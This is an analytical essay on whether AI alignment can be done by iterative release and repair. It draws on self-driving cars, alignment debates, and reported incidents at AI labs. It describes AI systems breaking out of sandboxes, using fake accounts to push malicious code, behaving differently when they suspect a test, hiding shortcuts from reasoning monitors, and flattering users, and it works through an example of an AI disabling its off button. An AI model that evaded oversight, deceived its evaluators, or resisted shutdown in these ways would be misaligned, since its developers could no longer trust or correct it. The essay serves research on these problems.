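The division between narrow and general systems is becoming less clear because developers are putting general-purpose models into cars. In December 2025 Waymo described a component based on Google's Gemini that helps its software interpret unusual scenes. For example, lidar may show a clear lane beside a burning vehicle, but a model with broad knowledge can recognise that the car should take another route. This could help with distribution shift, since the model may have learned about fires and floods from text and pictures even if the fleet has rarely encountered them.

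Using a pretrained model to drive can also introduce some alignment problems that narrower driving systems lack. The model may know about school bus laws, but also about recalls, safety tests and the company that built it. Nobody has shown that this knowledge affects its driving, and after fine-tuning on road data it may have little effect. Researchers could check by giving the model the same scene with and without signs that it is in a test, such as a closed track or a simulator's unnatural lighting, and comparing the paths it chooses.

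A language model in a self-driving car still has a narrow range of actions. Its advice is turned into a path for the car, and ordinary software can reject a path that leads through a barrier. These cars are therefore a promising test bed for keeping a poorly understood general model within strict limits, but they are much less useful for learning how to align such a model when its actions aren't limited to driving and users can ask it to do almost anything.

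## The argument that alignment must work the first time

Waymo could repair its cars after each failure because it still controlled them. Its engineers could read the logs, change the software and keep the fleet off the freeways in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people would lose this control after a serious failure by an AI much more capable than they are. He set out the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). In outline, it runs as follows:

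1. At some point developers will build an AI that could cause irreversible harm, such as killing everyone or taking permanent control.
2. They can safely test only systems that cannot yet do this, and those systems differ from the dangerous one in ways that matter for alignment.
3. If the dangerous system turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be able to stop it and repair it.

Alignment therefore has to work on the first critical try, the first time a system is powerful enough that people could not undo a failure.

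Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for perfection. He also doesn't think the problem is impossible. He expects that if people had unlimited retries, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "It" is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they compare aligning such an AI to launching a space probe, building a safe nuclear reactor and securing a computer system.

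### Space probes and software updates

Yudkowsky returned to space probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, after it had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent an update to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and engineers never regained contact. If an update cut a Waymo car off from the network, a technician could drive out to it.

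Developers can only fix a failure with an update if the update system still works. Viking 1's was damaged by accident, but a misaligned AI might deliberately disable its developers' controls, because being corrected would stop it from pursuing its goals.

The Mars Observer probe, which cost $813 million, illustrates the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the physics well, but tests on Earth could not fully reproduce 11 months in space.

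These examples show that careful engineers can fail when they get only one try, but not how likely failure is. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins.

### Learning something and learning enough

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith argues that having only one try need not be alarming, because the risk of failure can be small. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison, but the risk is tiny. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try, as when engineers landed astronauts on the moon after learning enough from lower-stakes tests.

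The argument holds only if tests on weaker AI will teach developers too little. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, accepts that the first critical try has to succeed. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand, which Christiano rejects. Yudkowsky denies making that claim. In his 2022 list, he writes that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, though he is very pessimistic about how far the lessons will carry over.

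Yudkowsky compares the problem to finding out whether you can trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. A thief who is waiting for the billion will repay the loan, just as an honest person would. The test is useful only if thieves sometimes keep the ten dollars.

Suppose a new AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned AI shows signs of it in 1% of tests. After 300 tests with no such signs, the chance that the AI is misaligned falls to about 5%. But if a misaligned AI never shows signs of it in tests, the chance stays at 50% no matter how many tests are run.

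Sam Marks, another critic of Yudkowsky's argument, expects AI systems to make some mistakes that developers can learn from, because the systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, Marks added that the value of studying weaker systems depends on how much time developers have with them, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble later ones. Nobody has measured how much of what developers learn this way carries over to superintelligence, so historical analogies can't settle the disagreement. Experiments on current models are more relevant, but they don't test whether their results hold for superintelligence.

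Gradual progress should help, because each system would more closely resemble the one before it. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier argued that slow, continuous progress would give people "more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this. Collier replied that the argument for gradual progress shows only that people *might* be fine, and that the book had not adequately addressed that argument.

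Smaller steps make tests more informative, but one of those steps may still give an AI the power to prevent further repairs. Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when this is happening.

### One powerful AI or many

Carlsmith also questions whether any single AI has to become that powerful. He describes four situations in which AI systems could disempower everyone:

- One system could do it alone.
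- Several systems could do it by coordinating.
- Several systems could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- The same could happen over a long period, if people failed to correct each attempt in time.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent the first situation by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. But people would probably rely on other AI systems to do this, for example to defend computer networks against a superhuman hacker, and those systems could be dangerous as a group. Limiting their communication might keep them from coordinating, but they could still act at the same time for the same reason.

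During San Francisco's power cut, many of Waymo's cars sent requests for help at once, a mild example of systems failing together without coordinating. Copies of one AI model could likewise share a fault that shows up in all of them during a war or natural disaster.

### How the repair loop can fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth looks for other ways that releasing a system, watching it and repairing it can fail. He begins with two widely discussed dangers, sudden gains in capability and deception, but considers other failure modes more robust.

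**Sudden capability gains.** If an AI becomes much more capable in one jump, the design that developers happen to be using has to be right already. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay recast this kind of problem as a race between a system going off course and people correcting it. In symbols, repair works only if

*T*(notice) + *T*(repair) < *T*(irreversible harm)

Waymo finished repairing its school bus fault eight weeks after the first known event the fault caused. That was too long for the parents, but the faulty software could not use the time to make itself harder to replace. Self-driving cars are evidence that a new release can quickly change an entire fleet's behaviour, but they are not an example of a system escaping its developers' control.

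**Deception.** An AI may behave well only because it detects that people are watching. Today's narrow driving systems give no evidence about this, since they don't model the engineers who test them. Yudkowsky argues that deception would also hide other problems. If deception appears about midway through the sequence of superintelligence's alignment problems, roughly half of those problems will first appear after AI has begun to deceive.

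Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. Solving it would let them study the remaining problems, which would hardly change the outcome if deception stayed unsolved. This is a good answer as long as a solution for weaker systems still works on stronger ones.

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop the program from reporting others. He argues that training AI on human ratings also hides problems, because it rewards bad behaviour that people routinely overlook along with good behaviour. This happens even if the AI has no intention of deceiving anyone.

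For example, developers of self-driving cars save recordings from around the time of hard braking and collisions. If they trained their software to trigger fewer of these recordings, they could end up rewarding a car for rolling gently past a stopped school bus, which wouldn't trigger one. There is no evidence that Waymo does this. Companies can also hide problems themselves, as Cruise did when its first report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

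Independent checks may be a partial remedy. Waymo didn't control the cameras on Austin's school buses, so they could reveal failures that its own monitoring missed. Developers of general-purpose models can similarly keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the model.

Wentworth is most worried about companies that keep training until they can no longer see a problem. The AI company Anthropic has published a plan close to this. Its researchers would train and test a system repeatedly until it appeared well aligned, then keep monitoring it after release. But they would change plans if the system kept failing in consistent ways. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, removing misbehaviour that is easy to detect will be enough only if alignment turns out to be easy.

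Testing can miss a danger that nobody knows to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the owner publishes the plans without asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. Running it for longer wouldn't reveal this, because nobody is testing it as a weapon.

An AI adviser could suggest a question that people hadn't thought to ask, but they may be unable to judge its advice. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it is part of a magic ritual, the lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right. He would also need some of that knowledge to choose a better expert.

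Waymo's school bus fault is a milder version. The company's engineers apparently hadn't tested for it, but any parent who saw it happen could recognise the failure without understanding the software. Iteration can correct this kind of oversight if people notice the failure while the harm is still limited.

Some harms appear slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a short laboratory test could not reveal what decades of exposure would do to people. American drivers began using it in the 1920s, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

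Driverless cars could also have slow effects that wouldn't show up in crash rates, such as more traffic from empty vehicles, but it is too early to know. Slow harm can sometimes be stopped or reversed. Governments eventually removed lead from petrol, though this didn't undo the damage to people it had already harmed.

Wentworth takes his main example of a goal that nobody can measure from Christiano. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to check. Learning to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her is much harder. If people reward the AI when Bob feels well informed, it may learn to make him feel that way without improving his understanding.

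Driving mostly avoids this problem because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and researchers can count them, if imperfectly. Developers of a general-purpose model often have to measure approval instead, since nobody can directly measure whether its advice made someone's life better.

### Where research should concentrate

Wentworth thinks that if iteration works for AI alignment, people will probably survive anyway. He concludes that researchers who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on cases where iteration fails.

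That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose iteration has a 50% chance of working, and people have a 90% chance of surviving if it works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Their overall chance of surviving is then 47.5%, and about nine tenths of the danger comes from the cases where iteration fails.

Suppose iteration has a 50% chance of working. A research programme that raised the chance of survival from 90% to 94% where iteration works would raise the overall chance by 2 percentage points. One that raised it from 5% to 6% where iteration fails would add only half a point. A programme that raised the chance of iteration working from 50% to 55% would add more than 4 points.

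These numbers are invented, but they show that which cases are best to work on depends on what researchers can change as well as where the danger is. Wentworth is right that the harder cases leave more room for improvement. Christiano's research focuses on difficult cases, but he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival may come from easier ones.

The strongest argument for Wentworth's view is that hidden and irreversible failures are neglected. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix failures that their customers notice. But as Christiano acknowledges, they can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't make them solve it in time. This is a good reason for some researchers to work on hidden and irreversible failures, even if most keep working on visible ones.

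### Making more repairs possible

Other alignment researchers object that developers have some control over whether iteration works. Developers could make each model only slightly more capable than the last and wait until they understood it before training another. They could also limit what a model can access and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. These measures would make the next system more familiar and give people more time to recover from a failure.

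Rohin Shah argued in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky that some safeguards raise the level of intelligence at which a failure would cause extinction, even though they don't solve alignment. For example, to cause extinction, an AI that proposes plans without carrying them out would have to write one whose danger people failed to recognise. Such safeguards could let people get useful work from AI before it reached the most dangerous level. Yudkowsky thinks they would help little, because plans powerful enough to protect the world from other AIs would be too complicated for people to check.

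Better testing rules can also make iteration safer. Suppose a misaligned model passes a set of tests by luck 5% of the time, and its developers keep retraining it until a version passes. If 20 successive versions are all misaligned, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

To keep that chance at about 5%, the tests must be strict enough that each misaligned version has only a 1 in 400 chance of passing. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that misaligned versions pass only by luck. A model that recognises the tests could pass much more often.

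Getting enough time may be the hardest part. A company that waits to understand its model can lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Yudkowsky also objects that a weak but safe AI wouldn't prevent someone else from building a dangerous one. Slowing development would therefore require companies to agree to it or governments to set rules they could enforce.

### Iterating towards a correctable AI

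In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) considers a favourable case in which developers have trained a roughly corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it and switch it off. The AI consists of thousands of cooperating copies, each about as capable as a very clever person. It reasons in language people can read, specialists inspect its internal workings, and its human supervisor is wise and cautious. But its training examples contained mistakes, so it has learned a slightly wrong idea of what corrigibility means.

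Could its developers carefully improve it until it was fully corrigible? Harms and Wentworth both think they would probably fail, but Wentworth is sure of it and Harms isn't. Harms estimates that sudden capability gains have a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

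Harms presents this as thinking aloud, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the dangers are independent. Without that assumption, the same three estimates are compatible with any chance of success from 0 to 30%. The chance would be near 30% if a team good enough to avoid the most likely danger usually avoided the others too.

Wentworth replied that developers can reward an AI for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for harmful plans, but not for actually searching. The AI may be able to sound this way without searching, and may find that easier. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A student could cheat on one test, but a teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for explanations. Each success is some evidence that the student understands.

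Wentworth thinks this reasoning usually fails in practice because people misunderstand what their tests measure, and that they would often do better to ignore the results. This claim is too strong for cars. Traffic citations are an imperfect measure of how often Waymo's cars pass school buses, but they were good evidence that Waymo's repair had removed one fault. The objection is more persuasive for an AI's motives, because nobody has a similarly clear account of how those motives produce the AI's answers.

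### Agent foundations

Some researchers try to develop that account in theory first. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky described a plan to gather and fund people who could map "all the theoretical problems between here and there". The resulting field, agent foundations, uses mathematics to study what it means for a system to have goals, hold beliefs and reason about itself.

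Switching an AI off is a simple example. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if people press its off button first, which it thinks is 50% likely. It can also disable the button, for a penalty of 1 point. It would then get 9 points, compared with an average of 5 if it left the button alone, so it disables the button.

If the AI gets 10 points whenever people press the button, it has no reason to disable the button, because leaving it alone earns 10 points and disabling it earns 9. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If a repair loses the AI 0.1 points, it does better by letting the button break. If a press earned the AI 11 points, it would rather be switched off and might provoke people into pressing the button.

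Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Fallenstein studied this kind of compensation in 2015 and found that none of their proposals met all their requirements. That result is useful because a developer can reject a flawed design without building it. Christiano argues that the result is weak evidence about whether corrigibility is possible, because few people had worked on the problem.

MIRI also produced a positive result, logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, if it had no quick way to calculate a distant digit of pi, it would eventually assign each possible value a probability of about 10%. The method works like a market in which no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It is far too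 slow for practical use, and it doesn't provide a way to give an AI good goals.

Yudkowsky disagrees with critics who describe this work as an attempt to prove AI safe. He says mathematics cannot do this even in principle, and that researchers can have other reasons to think mathematically. The button example shows one such reason, because a few lines of arithmetic expose a flaw that readers could miss in a verbal description.

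### Counterexamples on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, looks for training methods that would work even in unfavourable cases. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a plausible AI on which it would fail. If they find such a case, they revise or abandon the method. Finding a counterexample can take minutes, whereas an experiment might require months and an AI that nobody has built.

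ARC's best-known problem concerns an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief tampers with a camera and takes the diamond, the picture may still show it, but the AI's internal calculations may contain the information that it is gone. ARC asked how developers could train the AI to report that information.

People can train the AI on cases where they know the correct answer, but two ways of answering fit all those cases. The AI could report whether the diamond is there, or it could report what a person watching the cameras would believe. The answers differ only when the cameras fool people, and people can't label those cases correctly. The CoinRun player's training similarly didn't distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

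A developer might favour the simpler way of answering, expecting honest answering to be simpler. ARC's counterexample is an AI that represents the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge into human terms is more complicated than imitating a human observer. In early 2022 ARC received 197 proposals for solving the problem and awarded $274,000 for promising ideas, but none of the proposals solved it in the worst case.

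The method's main weakness is that a counterexample may describe an AI that training would never produce, so researchers could reject a proposal that would have worked in practice. The method's advantage is that it makes researchers state their assumptions, such as that honesty is simpler than imitation, which experimenters can then investigate.

ARC has since worked on estimating rare failures. It looks for something between a full proof, which is usually impossible for a large neural network, and ordinary testing, which can miss rare events. The starting assumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless there is evidence that they are connected:

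E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*]

Here E means the average value. Mobileye made much the same assumption when it estimated that two sensing systems would rarely fail together. When somebody points out that fog affects both systems, the estimate has to change. ARC wants a general way to make and revise such estimates for the calculations inside a neural network.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC used small language models to test several methods for estimating the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected the estimate for this selective search, as some driving simulators do with violent braking. Extrapolating from the models' output scores was less accurate, but better than ordinary sampling. This was progress on a measurable problem, though a rare word from a small model is much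 easier to define than a harmful action by a powerful one.

### Theories also have to generalise

Critics usually say that theory-first alignment research has progressed too slowly, and some of its leading advocates agree. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity wasn't going to solve alignment. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its main work.

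Slow progress could mean that the problem is hard, that the approach is wrong or that too few people have tried. Christiano is cautious about drawing conclusions from slow progress, since society has spent very little effort on alignment compared with established sciences. AI-written proofs may speed up the mathematics but would help less with choosing definitions, such as what counts as letting people correct an AI.

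Even a finished theory would have to apply to systems nobody has seen. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on this in 2021, asking what his theory of highly capable, goal-seeking systems had correctly predicted in advance. Ngo wanted evidence that the theory's central ideas were precise enough to make predictions at all. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong test for some kinds of theory. Probability theory, for instance, is a tool for reasoning, so nobody expects it to predict a new planet.

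That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a developer still needs to know whether the mathematics describes their AI. The original RSS formula was based on simple physics and a valid proof, yet it did not account for a car with good brakes following a heavily loaded lorry. Other researchers could find that gap because cars and lorries already existed. A theory of superintelligence may contain a similar gap, and the people who rely on it may have no safe way to check.

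## What repeated release has taught about general-purpose models

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have released them without a finished theory of alignment. They train a model, test it, release it and use what goes wrong to improve the next one, much as Waymo does with its driving software.

### Learning through release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its approach to safety as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. It thought developers could practise for that moment only by treating weak models with great caution, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, each of which can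 teach developers how to make the next one safe.

OpenAI expects releases to show how people misuse its models and to give society time to adapt. It concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might release it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had made instead of the model itself.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, so it was already combining caution with learning from release. Brundage also argued that the new policy favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This matters because the first evidence of a new kind of failure is usually weak.

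Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also prefers experiment to theory, but relies less on public release. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that progress usually requires constant testing against reality, and that researchers who theorize without experiments could easily fixate on problems that never arise. Most of its evidence comes from training and testing models, which a company can do in private. Anthropic trained the first Claude in early 2022 and initially kept it private for safety research.

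Anthropic also warns that until very powerful AI exists, the evidence may look equally encouraging whether alignment is easy or extremely hard. A company could therefore fix one model after another and still not know how hard alignment is.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

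OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several scores, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

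An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main score gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 1. If approval has a weight of *w* and the main score a weight of 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − *w*) + *w* > (1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

which happens once *w* is above about 44%. Three changes that each shift 15% of the weight to approval would all pass separate tests, because candid answers would still win. Combined, they raise *w* to 45%, and training starts to favour flattery.

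OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

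The user trial was a poor test for flattery because people often enjoy it. A trial with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Staged release works for cars partly because passengers don't usually rate a taxi more highly for driving badly, such as by passing a stopped school bus.

OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with eight weeks from the first known school bus event to Waymo's completed repair. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to make a harmful decision,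 that would be 5,000 people, most of whom would probably never report it.

Restoring the old version of GPT-4o reversed the update's effect, but the model still had an underlying tendency toward sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time before the update. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' judgement. It also planned to offer some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.

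OpenAI correctly concluded that real use reveals problems that tests miss, but it could have found its model's sycophancy before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification for its models has a whole section against sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests checked whether the model followed that section.

### A smaller release that OpenAI paused

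OpenAI's later experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods is better evidence for its policy. Before any public release, OpenAI gave access to a limited group of its staff and monitored what the model did. The model kept going where earlier models had stopped, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to contain it.

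OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. One occurred in a test where OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them publicly. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions.

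OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember better helped. It also added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

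OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access. After several weeks, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

This is close to Waymo's process and has the same weakness, because tests built from past failures reveal less about new kinds of failure. The evidence also comes from the company that wants to release the model. Still, the release was small enough that OpenAI could stop it, and the repair addressed forgotten instructions, a cause of failure that could affect many tasks.

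### Fewer sandbox violations and more suspicion

Anthropic has reported a much larger improvement. It tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%.

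A car company that cut a fault by 92% in realistic trials would have good reason to expect a similar fall on the road. There is less reason to expect this of Mythos 5.2, because it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

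A little algebra shows why suspicion matters. Let *a* be the share of test scenarios in which a model suspects a test and changes its behaviour because of it. Let *x* be its rate of violations in those scenarios and *y* its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

*r* = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*

Developers mostly want to know *y*, because it better predicts what the model will do in real use. Since *x* can't be less than zero, *y* can be at most *r*/(1 − *a*). If *r* is 3.1% and *a* is 96%, *y* could be as high as 78%, and developers would learn almost nothing about real use from the good result.

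That is an extreme reading. AISI's figure comes from a different test, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave no differently. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to *a* in its own audits, using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts. With that value, *y* could be at most 5.4%, which would still be a large improvement on 39%.

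The comparison with Opus 5.5 also suggests that part of the gain is real. Anthropic found such awareness in 36% of that model's transcripts, yet its sandbox rate was almost the same as Mythos 5.2's. If awareness alone explained the low rates, the model that showed it more often would probably have had a noticeably lower rate. But both models showed it fairly often, so this is weak evidence.

cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The direction is uncertain because a model that suspects a test might behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. AISI saw something like the second possibility in July 2026, when it gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people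 and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it believes the people are simulated. This is sensible, since otherwise a model could excuse almost any failure in a test by doubting that the test was real.

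XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in this kind of situation, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately created a similar problem when they programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The closest equivalent for a language model is to run it on tasks copied from real use and compare the results with those of artificial tests. Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with suspicion of being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. Neither method is perfect, but either would help narrow the range between 5.4% and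 78%.

### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

Google found a different way that an apparent improvement can mislead. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that during one training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied that penalty to its written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

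These percentages don't directly give the total number of shortcuts. Suppose that the model took 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, that it hid 11.2% of all its shortcuts before the penalty and 36.4% after, and that it mentioned all the others in its reasoning. It would have mentioned 888 and hidden 112 at first. After a 61% fall, it would mention 346, which would be 63.6% of a new total of about 544, and hide about 198. A developer who read only the reasoning would see a 61% fall in shortcuts, but the total would have fallen by 46% and the number of hidden shortcuts would have risen by more than three quarters.

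This is a real case of Wentworth's prediction that training against visible problems can teach a system to hide them. If a system loses points for mentioning a shortcut but not for taking one quietly, training will favour taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

Google must have had a way to detect shortcuts besides reading the model's reasoning, because it counted shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention. A developer without such a check might have recorded the same run as a success. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This keeps the reasoning more useful as a warning, but it also leaves in some things developers would rather train away.

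### Limits on the size of each step

If lessons carry over better between similar models, developers could make iteration safer by keeping each new model close to the last. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

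Such an agreement needs a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over *N* words

perplexity = *e*^(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Perplexity is a single number that takes little compute to measure, and it usually falls as developers train larger models on more text.

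Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is particularly serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or pursuing a long task without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached its perplexity limit could use it to keep making its models more capable. But reinforcement learning is how GPT-4o learned to flatter its users. A limit meant to make development safer could therefore push companies towards the kind of training that most readily rewards models for looking good.

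Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far a model exceeds people. Language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at most useful work. A broader set of tasks would be a better measure, though companies would have to agree on the tasks and keep them out of training. The results could also be harder to trust if models recognise when they are being tested.

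Any limit on the difference between one model and the next would have to cover models that companies use only internally, since OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble before its public release. Somebody would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate. California could bar Waymo from its freeways until the company proved its cars could handle them, but a voluntary agreement between rivals has no such enforcer. Smaller steps between models mainly help with sudden gains in capability. Google's penalty concealed shortcuts within a single training run, so the limit would not have prevented that concealment.

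### Where the loop is weaker than in driving

The repair loop for cars requires a visible failure, limited harm, a cause that engineers can find and a repair that lasts. AI companies can store every word a model writes, while Waymo has to discard most of what its cameras record. This gives AI companies a clear advantage in meeting the first requirement, though someone still has to notice the failure.

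In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious. Reading those 9.2 million at one a minute would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model to check other models of the same family.

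Even a good monitor can miss things, so AISI treats its counts of attempted cheating as lower bounds. Failures in ordinary conversations are even harder to find, because when a chatbot tells someone what they want to hear, there is usually no outside evidence comparable to a school bus camera's footage of a self-driving car.

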